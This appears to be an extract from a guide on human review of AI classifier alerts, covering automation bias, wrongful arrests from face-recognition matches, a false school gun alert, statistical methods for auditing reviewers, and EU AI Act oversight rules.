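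Some physicians may have misunderstood the question and rated how often treated patients recovered, rather than how much the treatment improved recovery. Ratings for "highly sensitive" patients were close to 70 in both experiments, which was the recovery rate among treated patients. But that misunderstanding wouldn't explain the lower ratings for "less sensitive" patients, who recovered just as often when treated.

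Vinas and colleagues acknowledge that deferring to the label may have been reasonable, since the physicians knew nothing else about the patients or the disease. The physicians also didn't know whether anyone had validated the AI. In a real clinic, they would know more about each patient, but they would rarely learn the outcome so quickly and often would never learn it for the cases they dismissed.

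Experience alone is poor training for spotting a classifier's errors. Reviewers who see only the outcomes of flags they acted on will never find out which real cases they dismissed. An organisation can help by following up a random sample of both accepted and dismissed flags, then showing reviewers how often the classifier was wrong for each type of case.

### Which remedies have evidence behind them

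Giving the physicians feedback after every case did not solve the problem, and such feedback can make the prevalence effect worse. In the studies that Caruso and colleagues pooled, the shift in criterion was about one standard deviation larger when people learned after each image whether they had been right. When targets are rare, almost all of this feedback confirms that there was nothing to find. Feedback after a block of images did not noticeably enlarge the shift, but all the evidence on that came from one publication.

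Feedback seems more useful when reviewers get it on a set of cases with many targets. *Individual differences predict low prevalence visual search performance* describes seven remedies that Wolfe and colleagues tried in the laboratory, including having people search in pairs and making them respond more slowly. The only one that improved detection of rare targets was inserting short bursts of frequent targets, with feedback, between longer periods of rare targets without feedback. It also increased false alarms.

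Hopkin, in *Baggage Screeners Detect Danger Better with More Danger to Detect*, reports a similar result for newly trained airport screeners, who kept their improvement when threats became rare again after a burst of frequent ones. That rare-threat set was also their last, so practice may explain some of the improvement.

A hospital could adapt this by starting each session with a short practice set full of known classifier errors and showing reviewers the answers. Slipping known cases into the live queue may also help, but *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials* found limited benefit for kinds of targets that the inserted cases did not include. In *Comparing Breast Screening Protocols*, the method did not outperform a second reader.

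| Remedy | What it might improve | Evidence | Main drawback |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fewer alerts | Time per flag, and precision | Follows from the arithmetic, but the gain in accuracy needs a local test | A higher threshold misses more cases |
| Bursts of frequent errors with feedback | Detection of rare errors | Laboratory searches and airport trainees | More false alarms |
| Feedback after every ordinary case | Knowledge of the classifier's errors | Physicians still followed wrong labels, and feedback enlarged the prevalence effect | Teaches people to expect nothing |
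| Regular practice without the classifier | Unaided skill | Indirect and conflicting, from colonoscopy | Those cases lose the classifier's help |
| Rotation between tasks | Attention | Indirect, from the mind-wandering experiment | Staff must be competent at several tasks |

Occasional practice without the classifier may not be enough to preserve skill. The Polish doctors performed an average of 34 unaided colonoscopies each in the three months after the software arrived, and their detection rate still fell. But unaided cases let an organisation measure whether its reviewers are getting worse, which it can't do if they always see the classifier's output.

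Reducing false alerts is the best first step when reviewers don't have time to examine each flag, because practice and feedback can't help a reviewer who never opens the case. The organisation could stop sending repeat alerts about the same case, or switch off a category of alert that follow-up has shown to be almost always wrong. Raising the threshold is worthwhile only if missing more cases is acceptable. The sepsis model already missed two-thirds of sepsis cases, so the hospitals using it needed a better model more than a higher threshold.

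## Checking an alert against other evidence before anyone acts

A skilled reviewer with plenty of time can still confirm a false alert if the only evidence available is the image that misled the classifier. Police can have this problem when they use software to search for a suspect's face. At the passport gates described earlier, software compares a traveller with one photograph. In a face search, it compares a picture of the suspect, called the probe image, with every photograph in a database and returns a candidate list of the most similar people. An investigator then decides whether any of them is the suspect.

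### Why a larger database contains better lookalikes

If the suspect isn't in the database, the top candidate is the stranger who looks most like them. An investigator who compares the two faces again is checking the same resemblance that put the candidate on the list.

The larger the database, the closer that resemblance gets. Suppose strangers' similarity scores follow a bell curve, and one stranger in 100,000 looks enough like the suspect to fool most people. In a database of *N* strangers:

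$$\Pr(\text{at least one close lookalike})=1-\left(1-\frac{1}{100{,}000}\right)^{N}$$

| Strangers in the database | Median score of the best false match | Expected number of close lookalikes | Chance of at least one |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 3.2 standard deviations above average | 0.01 | 1% |
| 100,000 | 4.3 | 1 | 63% |
| 1,000,000 | 4.8 | 10 | Over 99.9% |

A close resemblance found among a million faces is much weaker evidence than the same resemblance found among the four people who had keys to the building. But a smaller database isn't necessarily safer, because it is less likely to include the real suspect.

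### How well people choose from a candidate list

In *Error Rates in Users of Automatic Face Recognition Software* (2015), White, Dunn and colleagues tested people on this task with real Australian passport photographs. Commercial software searched more than a million photographs for each applicant and returned a list of eight candidates. In half the lists, the researchers replaced one candidate with an older photograph of the applicant. Participants had 18 seconds to pick out the applicant or say that nobody matched.

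| Group | Number of people | Lists judged correctly |
|---|---|---|
| Specialist facial examiners | 7 | 69.1% |
| Passport review staff | 24 | 48.1% |
| Students and members of the public | 48 | 47.6% |

Someone who answered "nobody matches" every time would have scored 50%, catching no fraud but never accusing the wrong applicant. The review staff did no better than untrained people, even though they used this kind of software at work to check about 60 lists a day.

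The examiners did better because they picked the wrong person less often. They missed the right person about as often as everyone else. Avoiding wrong matches is the more useful skill for police work. Seven examiners are too few to give a precise error rate, however. Years in the job didn't predict accuracy in either group of staff, and individual scores ranged from 20% to 85%, so White and colleagues recommend choosing staff by testing them on the task.

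People also wrongly picked strangers more often than in earlier studies that used smaller databases, which the researchers attribute to the size of the search. Another result fits that explanation. Participants did slightly better on non-white applicants than on white ones (52% compared with 48%), the reverse of the usual finding. About three-quarters of Australian passport holders are white, so the software had far more people to choose from when searching for lookalikes of white applicants. The researchers say they can't be certain this was the cause.

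An investigator usually has more than 18 seconds, but often has a blurred surveillance image instead of a passport photograph. Real matches are also much rarer at a passport office than in the test, so the prevalence effect would probably make staff miss more of them. The software has improved since 2015, so the right person is on the list more often. When the right person isn't there, it probably also finds strangers who look more like the person being searched for.

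### What makes evidence independent

Suppose a search of a million photographs returns ten innocent lookalikes and has a 50% chance of also returning the real suspect. On average, that is half a right candidate for every ten wrong ones, so the odds that any one candidate is the suspect are 1 to 20, or about 5%. New evidence changes those odds as follows:

$$\text{new odds}=\text{old odds}\times\frac{\Pr(\text{evidence}\mid\text{suspect})}{\Pr(\text{evidence}\mid\text{innocent lookalike})}$$

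A second officer now compares the photographs. If the officer would accept every real suspect and half of the lookalikes, the ratio is 2, and the probability rises from 5% to only 9%. The officer may feel much surer than that, because few people picked at random would look so similar, but the software picked this person for the resemblance. Seeing the word "match" on the screen can also make people more willing to accept a resemblance, as happened in the face-matching experiments.

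Suppose phone records put the candidate in the right town on the right day. If the records would place every real suspect there but only one lookalike in 100, the ratio is 100 and the probability rises from 5% to 83%. The ratio would be much lower if the database held only local people, since many of the lookalikes would also have been in town.

An investigator can use the same test without any numbers by asking how often an innocent lookalike would pass the check:

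| Check | How often an innocent lookalike would pass | What it is good for |
|---|---|---|
| Another officer compares the same faces | Often | Ruling someone out if there is a clear difference |
| Different software searches with the same image | Often | Catching one program's peculiar errors |
| A witness picks the candidate from a set of photographs | Often, because the candidate resembles the person the witness saw | Weak support |
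| Height, build or tattoos that the search did not use | Sometimes | Ruling someone out |
| Phone, bank or travel records | Rarely, if the candidate lives far away | Supporting the match or ruling it out |
| Stolen goods, or money traced to the candidate | Rarely | Supporting the match |

A second look at the faces is still worth the few minutes it takes because it can rule people out, but it is a mistake to count it as confirmation.

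### Arrests that followed a face match

According to CBS News' *Florida man blames wrongful arrest on "error-prone" AI facial recognition*, more than a dozen wrongful arrests in recent years have been linked to facial recognition. Calculating an error rate would also require knowing how many searches police ran and how many correct arrests followed. The cases are more useful for showing which checks would have exposed the mistakes.

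#### Angela Lipps and the Fargo bank case

In spring 2025, someone used a fake ID to commit a series of bank frauds around Fargo, North Dakota. An investigator in neighbouring West Fargo ran the ID's photograph through facial recognition software, which returned a social-media picture of Angela Lipps, a grandmother in Tennessee. This account comes from her lawsuit, as described in ABC News' *Grandmother falsely accused of bank theft after alleged AI facial recognition match* (2026).

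West Fargo police shared the result with Fargo detectives, who assumed that West Fargo had also searched with the surveillance pictures. Fargo's police chief, Dave Zibolski, admitted in MPR News' *Fargo police chief apologizes for mistakes in AI-aided arrest* (2026) that this assumption was wrong. He pointed out that the person carrying a fake ID may not be the person pictured on it. Even a perfect match would therefore have identified the person on the card without showing who was in the bank.

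West Fargo detectives had the same match in a similar case and decided they didn't have enough evidence to charge anyone. Fargo sent its case to prosecutors. Zibolski at first defended the arrest by saying that the prosecutor and then a judge had found probable cause, the level of evidence that US law requires for an arrest. But they were reviewing the case that the police had put together, so their approval added no new evidence about who had been in the bank.

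The police department's timeline, in Coen (2026), in *Woman files $10 million lawsuit against City of Fargo and Police detective*, shows how late the checking began:

| Date in 2025 | Event |
|---|---|
| 1 July | Prosecutors issue charges and a judge issues a warrant |
| 14 July | Police arrest Lipps in Tennessee |
| 30 October | She arrives at the jail in Fargo's county |
| 5 December | Fargo police learn that she is in custody, according to Zibolski |
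| 12 December | Her lawyer tells prosecutors about evidence that may clear her |
| 19 December | A detective and a prosecutor interview her |
| 23 December | She leaves jail |

Lipps spent 162 days in custody. Bank records showed she was in Tennessee at the time of the frauds, and she was released 11 days after her lawyer raised this evidence. According to her own complaint, Tennessee held her for part of that time to resolve unrelated probation matters, so the face match doesn't explain all 162 days. Prosecutors dropped the charges, but in *Tennessee woman sues Fargo, city detective over AI-aided arrest* (Ratanpal, 2026), her lawyer said officials had never stated outright that she wasn't involved.

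The police have admitted the mistaken assumption about the surveillance pictures. Lipps's other claims are still allegations, including that her build, facial features and tattoos differed from those of the woman on the video, that the detective failed to investigate properly, and that the police already knew they shouldn't rely on a match alone.

That rule now appears in the Fargo Police Department's *Facial Recognition Technology Use*, a policy dated 25 March 2026, eight months after the arrest. It forbids arrests based solely on a match. A supervisor must also check that "additional independent investigative steps and evidence" support a case before it goes to a prosecutor. The policy's examples of further checks include interviews, phone data and bank records, any of which could have helped Lipps before her arrest.

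The policy doesn't define "independent", so an officer could count a second look at the photographs as independent. It requires officers to record the search in their reports, but it doesn't require them to tell the judge who issues the warrant how they found the suspect.

Fargo also barred its officers from using other police departments' software, first in a temporary directive described in Prairie Public's *Fargo PD's use of facial recognition technology is now under review* (2026). The ban makes searches easier to track, but a state agency that searched with the same ID photograph would have had the same problem. When Fargo finally submitted all the surveillance pictures, other people came to its attention, Zibolski said in KVRR's *Fargo Police admit errors in Angela Lipps investigation, implement new AI policy*. Any names from those searches need the same outside checks that Lipps's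 did.

#### Alain Vizcay Osorio and the Kentucky ruling

Police in Florence, Kentucky, arrested Alain Vizcay Osorio in 2024 on suspicion of cheque fraud. Prosecutors dropped the charges the following year after he showed that he hadn't been at the bank, according to ID Tech's *Judge Lets Wrongful-Arrest Suit Over Face Recognition Match Proceed* (2026). Osorio alleges in his lawsuit that the department's own policy treated a face recognition match only as a lead, and that the detective, Ryan Kilmer, failed to verify his identity. Kilmer denies wrongdoing.

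*FEDERAL JUDGE RULES DETECTIVE CAN BE SUED FOR JAILING MAN*, a newsletter's account of the lawsuit (Uniting Now, 2026), reports that the search returned Osorio's old booking photograph and a different man's Facebook profile, and that the lawsuit doesn't explain why Kilmer chose Osorio. If that is right, the detective knew that at least one of the two matches was false before doing any further work.

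On 6 November 2026, a federal judge, S. Chad Meredith, refused to dismiss the case. He wrote that the Constitution forbids arrests based on "nothing more than an uncorroborated conclusion by AI". For now, he also denied Kilmer qualified immunity, which protects officials who haven't violated clearly established law. The ruling means that Osorio's claims, if true, would amount to a violation. It doesn't establish what Kilmer did or bind other courts.

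Meredith also saw "good reason" to think a judge would have refused the warrant if Kilmer had fully explained how he settled on Osorio. An officer therefore has a duty both to find other evidence and to be open with the judge about how much there is.

#### Two Jacksonville cases

The second duty is central to a lawsuit over an arrest in Jacksonville Beach, Florida. In 2023, police were looking for a man who had allegedly tried to lure a child away from a McDonald's. Face-search software matched an image of the suspect to a Fort Myers man named Dillon. Police arrested him eight months later, according to *Florida law enforcement relied too heavily on AI, falsely arrested a suspect* (Waagmeester, 2026). Dillon told them he had been more than 300 miles away during the incident, and the authorities later cleared him.

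The American Civil Liberties Union (ACLU), which represents Dillon, alleges that the police already held evidence in his favour. The ACLU's *First Amended Complaint* (2026) says that a database of licence-plate readings indicated that his vehicles weren't in the county on the days around the incident. It says that the officer left this out of the warrant application, along with the poor quality of the probe image, Dillon's denial and the differences between his features and the suspect's. It also says that the suspect was supposed to be a "regular" at the restaurant, which would be unlikely for someone living in Fort Myers, as Dillon did.

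If those allegations are true, the police ran an independent check and then ignored the result. A rule that only requires officers to look for other evidence wouldn't have prevented that. The rule would also have to require them to report what they found, including anything that contradicted the alert.

In a separate case, Jacksonville sheriff's officers arrested an innocent man, called "Nick" in *How AI-powered bungling by Florida cops cost a father his freedom* (Payne, 2026). The arrest cost him $45,000, and a court ordered him separated from his daughter. A judge later ordered the case expunged, but a police report that should have been erased remained. The old accusation in it can mislead the next officer who looks him up.

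### The Kenwood High School gun alert

On the evening of 20 October 2025, a gun detector monitoring the cameras at Kenwood High School in Baltimore County, Maryland, raised an alert about a 16-year-old student who had been holding a crisp packet. The reviewers correctly judged it a false alarm.

| Time | Event | Time since the alert |
|---|---|---|
| 7:04 p.m. | The detector raises the alert | 0 minutes |
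| By 7:06 | Safety staff review the image and cancel the alert | 2 minutes |
| 7:17 | The principal, unaware of the cancellation, reports a possible weapon to the school's police officer | 13 minutes |
| 7:23 | Police respond | 19 minutes |

Armed officers handcuffed and searched the student and found no weapon.

The review of the gun detector's alert took no more than two minutes. Looking at the same image again worked because the detector had made a mistake that a person could easily see. A face search is harder to check this way because a lookalike may fool the software and the person for the same reason.

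The principal had received the alert but not the cancellation. For 11 minutes, the principal had outdated information and was able to set off an armed response. Better training for the reviewers would not have prevented this, and an audit that scored only their decision would have recorded a success.

The school system could have avoided this by holding each alert until someone had reviewed it. That would delay the response to a real gun by up to two minutes, if Kenwood is typical. Alternatively, the school system could send the alert to everyone at once and allow only the review desk to call the police about it. Staff could then start precautions that are easy to undo, such as locking a door, while the desk checks.

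Restricting who can call makes a large difference. Suppose six people receive each alert, any of them may call the police, and each has a 5% chance of missing a cancellation and calling anyway. If they make this mistake independently:

$$\Pr(\text{police called after a cancellation})=1-0.95^{6}\approx26\%$$

Across 200 cancelled alerts, the police would respond to about 53 false alarms. If only one equally fallible person could call, the number would be about ten.

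### A procedure for acting on an alert

The following steps are based on what went wrong in these cases. An organisation would have to set its own time limits and test them in drills.

1. Mark every alert as unconfirmed until someone has reviewed it. For a face search, record the image used, its quality and how many candidates came back.
2. Name the one person or desk that may escalate the alert, and a deputy for when they are away. Anyone who sees a gun with their own eyes can still call the police at once, because that is separate evidence.
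3. Before an arrest, find at least one piece of evidence that an innocent lookalike would probably fail to match. Look just as hard for evidence that would rule the person out.
4. Give whoever authorises the action the whole file, including the weaknesses of the match and any evidence against it.
5. Send a cancellation to everyone who received the alert, through the same channel, and have each of them acknowledge it.
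6. Require the person about to act to check the alert's current status first.

How much evidence step 3 requires should depend on the harm a mistake would do and the time available. The Fargo frauds were already over, and a month passed between the police sending the case to prosecutors and the warrant, so there was plenty of time to ask for bank records. With a possible gun in a school, there may be time only to look at another camera or ask a member of staff who can see the student. If the review desk hasn't answered within a minute or so, the alert should go to the police anyway, clearly marked as unconfirmed.

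A second person's approval, which some laws require, adds little at step 4 if that person sees only the match and the first officer's conclusion. The approver should see the original images and records and be able to reject the request. Requiring the approver to write down which evidence doesn't depend on the face would also help.

The police force should tell the investigator about an arrest the same day. The investigator should then promptly ask where the person was at the time of the crime and check the answer. According to their chief, Fargo's detectives did not know for almost five months that Lipps was in jail. If the evidence clears the person, the correction has to reach the jail, the prosecutor, the court and whoever runs each database that holds the accusation, and someone should confirm that they have all acted on it.

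## Measuring how well the review works

A trial before deployment can show that review helps, but the reviewers, the cases and the classifier will all change afterwards. To notice when review stops helping, an organisation needs a log of every case, including those that nobody flagged, and the true answer for at least some of them.

| What to record | Why |
|---|---|
| Classifier's version, score, threshold and output | Its errors can change after an update or a new threshold |
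| Independent read, if there is one | It shows what the reviewer would have decided alone |
| Final decision, and who made it | Comparing it with the two rows above shows who changed whose mind |
| Time taken, and which evidence the reviewer opened | A decision made without opening the scan isn't a review |
| Later truth, and its source | A biopsy is better evidence than a colleague's opinion |
| Why someone looked for the truth | A random check and a check prompted by symptoms need different treatment |

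The software should lock the independent read before it displays the output. Otherwise reviewers can go back and tidy up their first answer.

### Counting changes for better and worse

Suppose two teams each review 1,000 outputs from a classifier that is right 85% of the time. Reviewers first record their own judgment, which is right 80% of the time, then see the classifier's output and make a final decision. Each team overrides the classifier 140 times.

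| | Team A | Team B |
|---|---|---|
| Independent read wrong, final decision right | 65 | 100 |
| Independent read right, final decision wrong | 45 | 10 |
| Classifier wrong, final decision right | 55 | 90 |
| Classifier right, final decision wrong | 85 | 50 |
| Override rate | 14% | 14% |
| Final accuracy | 82% | 89% |

Team A turned 85 of the classifier's right answers into wrong ones and corrected only 55 of its errors, so the organisation would do better to use the classifier alone. The team's members may still feel that the system works, because they got 20 more cases right after seeing the output than before. Team B was more accurate than both the classifier and its own first reads. A manager who saw only the override rate, or the 86% agreement with the classifier, couldn't tell the two teams apart.

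Some of these differences could be due to chance. If *b* is the number of changes for the better and *c* the number for the worse, a quick test is:

$$|b-c|>2\sqrt{b+c}$$

Team A's loss relative to the classifier passes the test, since 30 is more than 23.7. Its gain over its own first reads narrowly fails, since 20 is less than 21. With the same proportions in 100 cases instead of 1,000, neither difference would come close to passing.

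An organisation that can't arrange an independent read of every case could ask for one on a random tenth of cases. Without any independent reads, it can still fill in the rows that compare the classifier with the final decision.

### The misses nobody looks for

To fill in the table, the screening clinic must know which patients have tumours, but it may learn this only for flagged patients, because the others go home without further tests. If it follows up only the 585 flagged patients, it will calculate a sensitivity of 100%, because the calculation leaves out the ten missed tumours. This distortion is called verification bias, and it arises when the chance of learning the truth about a case depends on the result of the test being evaluated.

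Li and Wang (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence for Thyroid Nodule Diagnosis*, warn that a research dataset limited to patients with complete test results may leave out low-risk patients, because doctors don't order every test for every thyroid lump. Those are the patients whom a good classifier might spare a biopsy.

Checking some unflagged cases can reveal what the classifier missed, but a small random sample may contain none of the missed cases. Suppose the clinic has experts re-examine 500 of the 9,415 unflagged scans, chosen at random, and the experts never miss a tumour. There is a 58% chance that they will find none of the ten tumours in the unflagged scans.

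Finding none would also prove much less than it seems to. If a share *p* of unflagged scans contain tumours, the chance of 500 clear results in a row is (1−*p*)<sup>500</sup>, which falls to 5% when *p* is about 3/500. Statisticians call this the rule of three: after zero events in *n* cases, the 95% upper limit on the rate is about 3/*n*. For the clinic:

$$\frac{3}{500}\times 9{,}415\approx 56\ \text{missed tumours}\qquad \text{sensitivity}\geq\frac{90}{90+56}\approx 62\%$$

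A clinic that found no misses in 500 checks therefore could not rule out that its classifier misses more than a third of tumours. If it had found one tumour in those 500 scans, it would estimate that there were about 19 among all the unflagged scans, and that the classifier's sensitivity was 83%.

The estimate improves a good deal with more weeks of checking. After ten similar weeks, the clinic would have checked 5,000 unflagged scans and could expect to have found about five tumours among them. If it found exactly five, the estimated sensitivity would be 91%, with a 95% confidence interval from 80% to 97%.

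#### Checking more cases near the threshold

A classifier that ranks cases well has most of its misses just below the threshold, so checks there are more likely to find one. Suppose 1,000 of the unflagged scans score just below the threshold and contain eight of the ten missed tumours, while the other 8,415 contain two. The table compares three ways to divide the 500 checks. The typical error is the standard deviation of the estimated number of misses.

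| Checks just below the threshold | Checks on lower scores | Chance of finding at least one miss | Typical error |
|---|---|---|---|
| In proportion, by simple random choice | In proportion | 42% | 13 |
| 200 | 300 | 84% | 9 |
| 450 | 50 | 99% | 19 |

Moving some checks towards the threshold improves the estimate about as much as doubling a simple random sample would. If the clinic moved nearly all of them there, it would almost always find a missed tumour, but the estimate would get worse, because each tumour found in the 50 checks left for the lower scores would count as 168.

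Even the better split doesn't improve the worst case. If the 300 checks on lower scores find nothing, by the rule of three there could still be up to about 84 tumours in that group alone. That number will only come down with more checks on low scores or good evidence from elsewhere that such scores are safe.

#### The Begg–Greenes correction

Once the clinic has checked some groups more heavily than others, it can't simply pool the results. Colin Begg and Robert Greenes published the standard correction in 1983. It estimates the number of real positives in each group from the cases that someone checked, then adds up the groups:

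$$\text{sensitivity}=\frac{\sum_{\text{groups called positive}}N_g\,p_g}{\sum_{\text{all groups}}N_g\,p_g}$$

*N<sub>g</sub>* is the number of cases in a group and *p<sub>g</sub>* is the share of its checked cases that turned out to be positive.

The correction can measure both the classifier and the whole review. The reviewer in the original example upheld 131 flags and dismissed 454, nine of which were real tumours. The dismissed flags need checks too, because the patients whose flags were dismissed also went home.

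| Group | Cases | Checked | Tumours found | Estimated tumours |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flags the reviewer upheld | 131 | 131 | 81 | 81 |
| Flags the reviewer dismissed | 454 | 100 | 2 | 9 |
| Unflagged, just below the threshold | 1,000 | 200 | 2 | 10 |
| Unflagged, lower scores | 8,415 | 300 | 0 | 0 |

The reviewer had upheld 81 of the 85 tumours that the checks found, so the review's uncorrected sensitivity is 95%. Its corrected sensitivity is 81 out of 100, or 81%. The classifier's sensitivity is 98% uncorrected and 90% corrected.

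The correction assumes that, within each group, the checked cases resemble the unchecked ones. Random selection ensures this, apart from chance differences. If the clinic relied on patients who came back with a lump, it would find tumours at a higher rate than in the group as a whole, and the correction would multiply that error. The log should therefore record why each case was checked.

### Seeded cases

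The experts who check unflagged scans will miss some tumours. If they miss 30%, as radiologists at work did in the experiment by Evans and colleagues, there could still be up to about 81 missed tumours even if 500 checks find none, and sensitivity could be as low as 53%.

Seeded cases can measure how much reviewers miss. Airports use them in baggage screening through threat image projection, in which software inserts a false image of a gun, knife or bomb into the X-ray of a passenger's bag. After making a decision, the screener sees a message saying that the threat was a test or that they missed one.

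In *Using threat image projection data for assessing individual screener performance* (2005), Hofer and Schwaninger examined whether these results could be used to assess individual screeners. They recommended pooling results until there are enough to analyse, and using a large library of images that represents what screeners have to find. They also advised allowing for the difficulty of each image, since a knife seen edge-on in a cluttered bag is harder to spot than a knife lying flat in an empty bag.

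Pooling matters because a few seeded cases give only a rough estimate of a reviewer's catch rate. A reviewer who catches 8 out of 10 could have a true catch rate between 44% and 97%. For one who catches 80 out of 100, the range is 71% to 87%.

The evidence described earlier gives less reason to use seeding as a way to make people more attentive.

#### How reviewers recognise a test

Reviewers who recognise test cases can score perfectly on them and still miss real ones. In baggage screening, a gun inserted into an X-ray image may have unnaturally sharp edges or lie at an angle that would be impossible in a real bag. If the image library is small, screeners will start to recognise individual pictures, helped by the message they see after each test. In an office, a test might stand out because the patient has no earlier records, the date format is old, or it always arrives on Monday morning.

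An organisation can test whether reviewers recognise seeded cases by showing them 50 seeded cases and 50 ordinary positives after the review and asking which were which. Guessing would get about 50 right, so a score above 60 suggests that the seeded cases are recognisable. It's best to build seeded cases from real past cases that contain errors the classifier actually makes, and to retire each one after a few uses.

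Even if reviewers can't recognise the seeded cases, the test will probably overstate how many tumours they normally catch. Adding 20 known tumours to the 500 checks would raise the share of tumours from about 0.1% to 4%, which would weaken the prevalence effect, so reviewers would miss fewer of them. The measured catch rate is therefore closer to an upper limit than an average.

The organisation also has to remove each test before anyone acts on it. A seeded gun alert that was not removed in time could bring armed police, as the cancelled alert at Kenwood High School did, so tests in such a system should go only to the review desk.

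### Blind second review

Seeded cases cover only the errors that someone thought to plant. To find other errors, a second qualified person can judge a random sample of finished cases without seeing the classifier's output or the first reviewer's decision. These cases should be mixed into that person's ordinary work, since people who know they are auditing may take more care than the first reviewer did.

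If the two reviewers disagree on 10% of cases, the margin of error depends on the sample as follows:

| Cases reviewed again | 95% margin of error |
|---|---|
| 100 | ±6 points |
| 400 | ±3 points |
| 1,600 | ±1.5 points |

These sample sizes apply to each group the organisation wants to measure. A sample of 400 drawn from all the clinic's scans would contain only about 18 dismissed flags, so dismissed flags need a separate sample. Detecting a change takes more cases than measuring a level. To have an 80% chance of detecting that disagreement has doubled from 5% to 10%, the organisation needs about 430 cases from before the change and 430 from after it.

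A disagreement between two reviewers doesn't show which one was wrong. *Active Learning Under Expert-Budget Constraints* (Kim, Chang and colleagues, 2026) cites research by Krause and colleagues on graders of eye photographs, in which the same output could count as correct or as an error depending on the expert consulted. A third expert or a better test should settle the disagreements and ideally check a few of the agreements too, because two reviewers with the same training may make the same mistake.

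### When reviewed labels retrain the classifier

Many organisations use reviewers' decisions to train the next version of the classifier. This saves labelling work, but every wrong output a reviewer accepts enters the training data as a correct answer.

Kim and colleagues built a system of this kind at a hospital in Seoul. Software marked possible signs of diabetic eye disease on photographs of the retina, ophthalmologists corrected the marks, and the corrected images trained the next version. Over eight rounds the training set grew from 81 images to 481. After the seventh round, 55% of the best version's marks were right and it found 41% of the lesions, so the doctors had many wrong marks to remove and many missed lesions to add.

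The researchers also compared labelling with and without the software's suggestions, using two ophthalmologists and 36 paired images. The doctors confirmed more lesions when they had the suggestions (*p* = 0.0058), with no clear difference in the time per image (*p* = 0.52). At least 84% of the increase came from microaneurysms, tiny bulges in blood vessels that doctors easily overlook.

Kim and colleagues interpret this as better detection, which is plausible because the lesion is so easy to miss. But the number of confirmed lesions would also rise if doctors accepted false marks on ambiguous red dots, and the next version, trained on those marks, would then produce more of them. Distinguishing better detection from accepted errors requires a reference answer that doesn't depend on the suggestions.

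Suppose reviewers catch 82% of digit slips but only 31% of rule errors, as in the greenhouse-gas experiment by Beck and colleagues. A classifier makes 50 errors of each kind in 1,000 outputs, and its next version learns exactly what the reviewed labels teach it:

| | First version | Next version |
|---|---|---|
| Digit slips | 50 | 9 |
| Rule errors | 50 | About 34 |
| Share of errors that reviewers catch | 57% | 42% |

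The classifier now makes fewer than half as many errors as before. But most of the remaining errors are of a kind that reviewers seldom notice, so the reviewers' catch rate falls even though they work exactly as before. The estimate of 42% is probably optimistic, because it assumes that reviewers are as likely to catch an error the second time as the first, whereas a reviewer who doesn't know the rule will accept the same error every time.

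The organisation therefore needs a test set that people label without seeing any classifier's output and that is never used for training. If a new version of the classifier does better on reviewed labels but no better on these blind ones, it has learned to match the reviewers' labels. Seeded cases must also stay out of the training data, or the classifier will learn the planted errors.

### Checking that the review took place

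These methods assume that somebody reviewed the cases at all. In New York, police policy requires a second analyst to look at each face match and a supervisor to approve it before it goes to detectives. On 17 November 2026, the city's inspector general for the police published a report on the department's face searches. The Chief's *NYPD facial recognition practices face new scrutiny in watchdog report* describes the report's main findings as gaps in training, oversight and record keeping.

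About 8,700 searches in 2025, roughly a third, went ahead without the supervisor's review, according to CaraComp's *Biometrics* (2026), a summary of press reports by a company that sells face-comparison software. It attributes the missing reviews to the department's Intelligence Division, but the year's total of about 26,000 searches to the Facial Identification Section. CaraComp's *Facial Recognition Systems* (2026), published five days earlier, attributes all 26,000 searches to the Intelligence Division, which fits the numbers better because 8,700 is about a third of 26,000.

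The earlier article also reports that investigators had used photographs of well-known people as stand-ins for suspects, which department policy forbids. A supervisor who opened the probe image could have stopped such a search in seconds.

Biometric Update's *NYPD uses obtuse language to avoid revealing what surveillance biometrics it deploys* reports an earlier finding that the inspector general's office couldn't audit these searches because of how different agencies made requests and altered the original images. Daily Dot reported that the police rejected 14 of 15 recommendations on surveillance technology, including two about how they used and audited face recognition. The Legal Aid Society (2025), which defends people in New York's courts, alleged that a unit of the Intelligence Division was producing matches after the Facial Identification Section had failed to find any, and wasn't documenting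 its searches properly.

A count of missing reviews is useful, but it measures compliance rather than accuracy. Some of the 8,700 matches may have been wrong, and so may some of the matches that supervisors approved. In April 2025, police arrested Trevis Williams after a face search, although he is 6 feet 2 inches tall and says the man they wanted was 5 feet 6. A supervisor who compared only the two faces could easily have approved that match.

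An auditor should draw the sample from the search software's records, because a search that skipped review may not appear in the review file. A random sample of 300 searches is enough to estimate the share that skipped review to within about five percentage points. For each search, the auditor can check whether the approval came before the detectives received the name, and whether the supervisor opened both images.

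The auditor should also count how often supervisors rejected a match. If they approved every match, either the analysts' work was excellent or the approval was a formality. A blind second review of some approved matches would help to show which. Including some matches that supervisors never reviewed would help to show whether the missing reviews would have caught any errors.

### Warning signs

Most of these signs can have either a harmless or a worrying explanation, so each should be investigated before anyone changes the system.

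| Sign | Likely causes | How to find out |
|---|---|---|
| Reviewers agree with the classifier more each month | The classifier has improved, or reviewers have stopped questioning it | Compare independent reads with final decisions |
| The log shows no missed cases | Nobody checks unflagged cases, or the sample is too small | Apply the rule of three to the number checked |
| Reviewers catch nearly all seeded cases but miss many real ones | They recognise the tests, or the tests are too easy | Ask them to pick out the seeded cases |
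| Decisions get faster | Reviewers have gained experience, or they have too many cases | Compare accuracy on fast and slow decisions of similar difficulty |
| One reviewer overrides far more than the others | That reviewer gets harder cases, has better judgement or distrusts the classifier | Give several reviewers the same cases blind |
| A retrained classifier scores higher on reviewed labels only | Accepted errors have entered the training data | Test it on labels that people made without its output |
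| Approvals arrive in batches, or after someone has acted | People are signing for reviews that they didn't do | Compare approval times with the times when reviewers opened the files |
| Searches outnumber review records | People are skipping reviews or failing to log them | Trace a random sample of searches from start to finish |

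## What the law requires of human review

An organisation may have to keep a person in the process even when its own tests show the classifier does better alone. In the European Union, two laws can require this. The AI Act sets human oversight duties for systems it classes as high-risk, but these duties don't apply yet. The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) already restricts decisions that a machine makes about people by itself, and in 2026 a regulator fined Uber almost €825 million under those restrictions.

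### Oversight under the AI Act

The Act divides duties between the provider, which develops a system, and the deployer, which uses it. The European Commission's *Article 14* gives the official text of the main oversight rule. Providers must design high-risk systems so that people can oversee them effectively. As far as is appropriate and proportionate, overseers must be able to:

- understand what the system can and can't do, and notice anomalies and unexpected performance
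- remain aware of automation bias, which the Act describes as a possible tendency to rely or over-rely on the output automatically
- interpret the output correctly
- disregard, override or reverse the output in any particular case
- stop the system safely

Article 14 sets no minimum for how many errors overseers must catch. Its wording on automation bias also offers less protection than it seems to, because being aware of the bias often doesn't prevent it. Vicente and Matute's participants knew roughly how often the AI was wrong and still followed many of its wrong labels.

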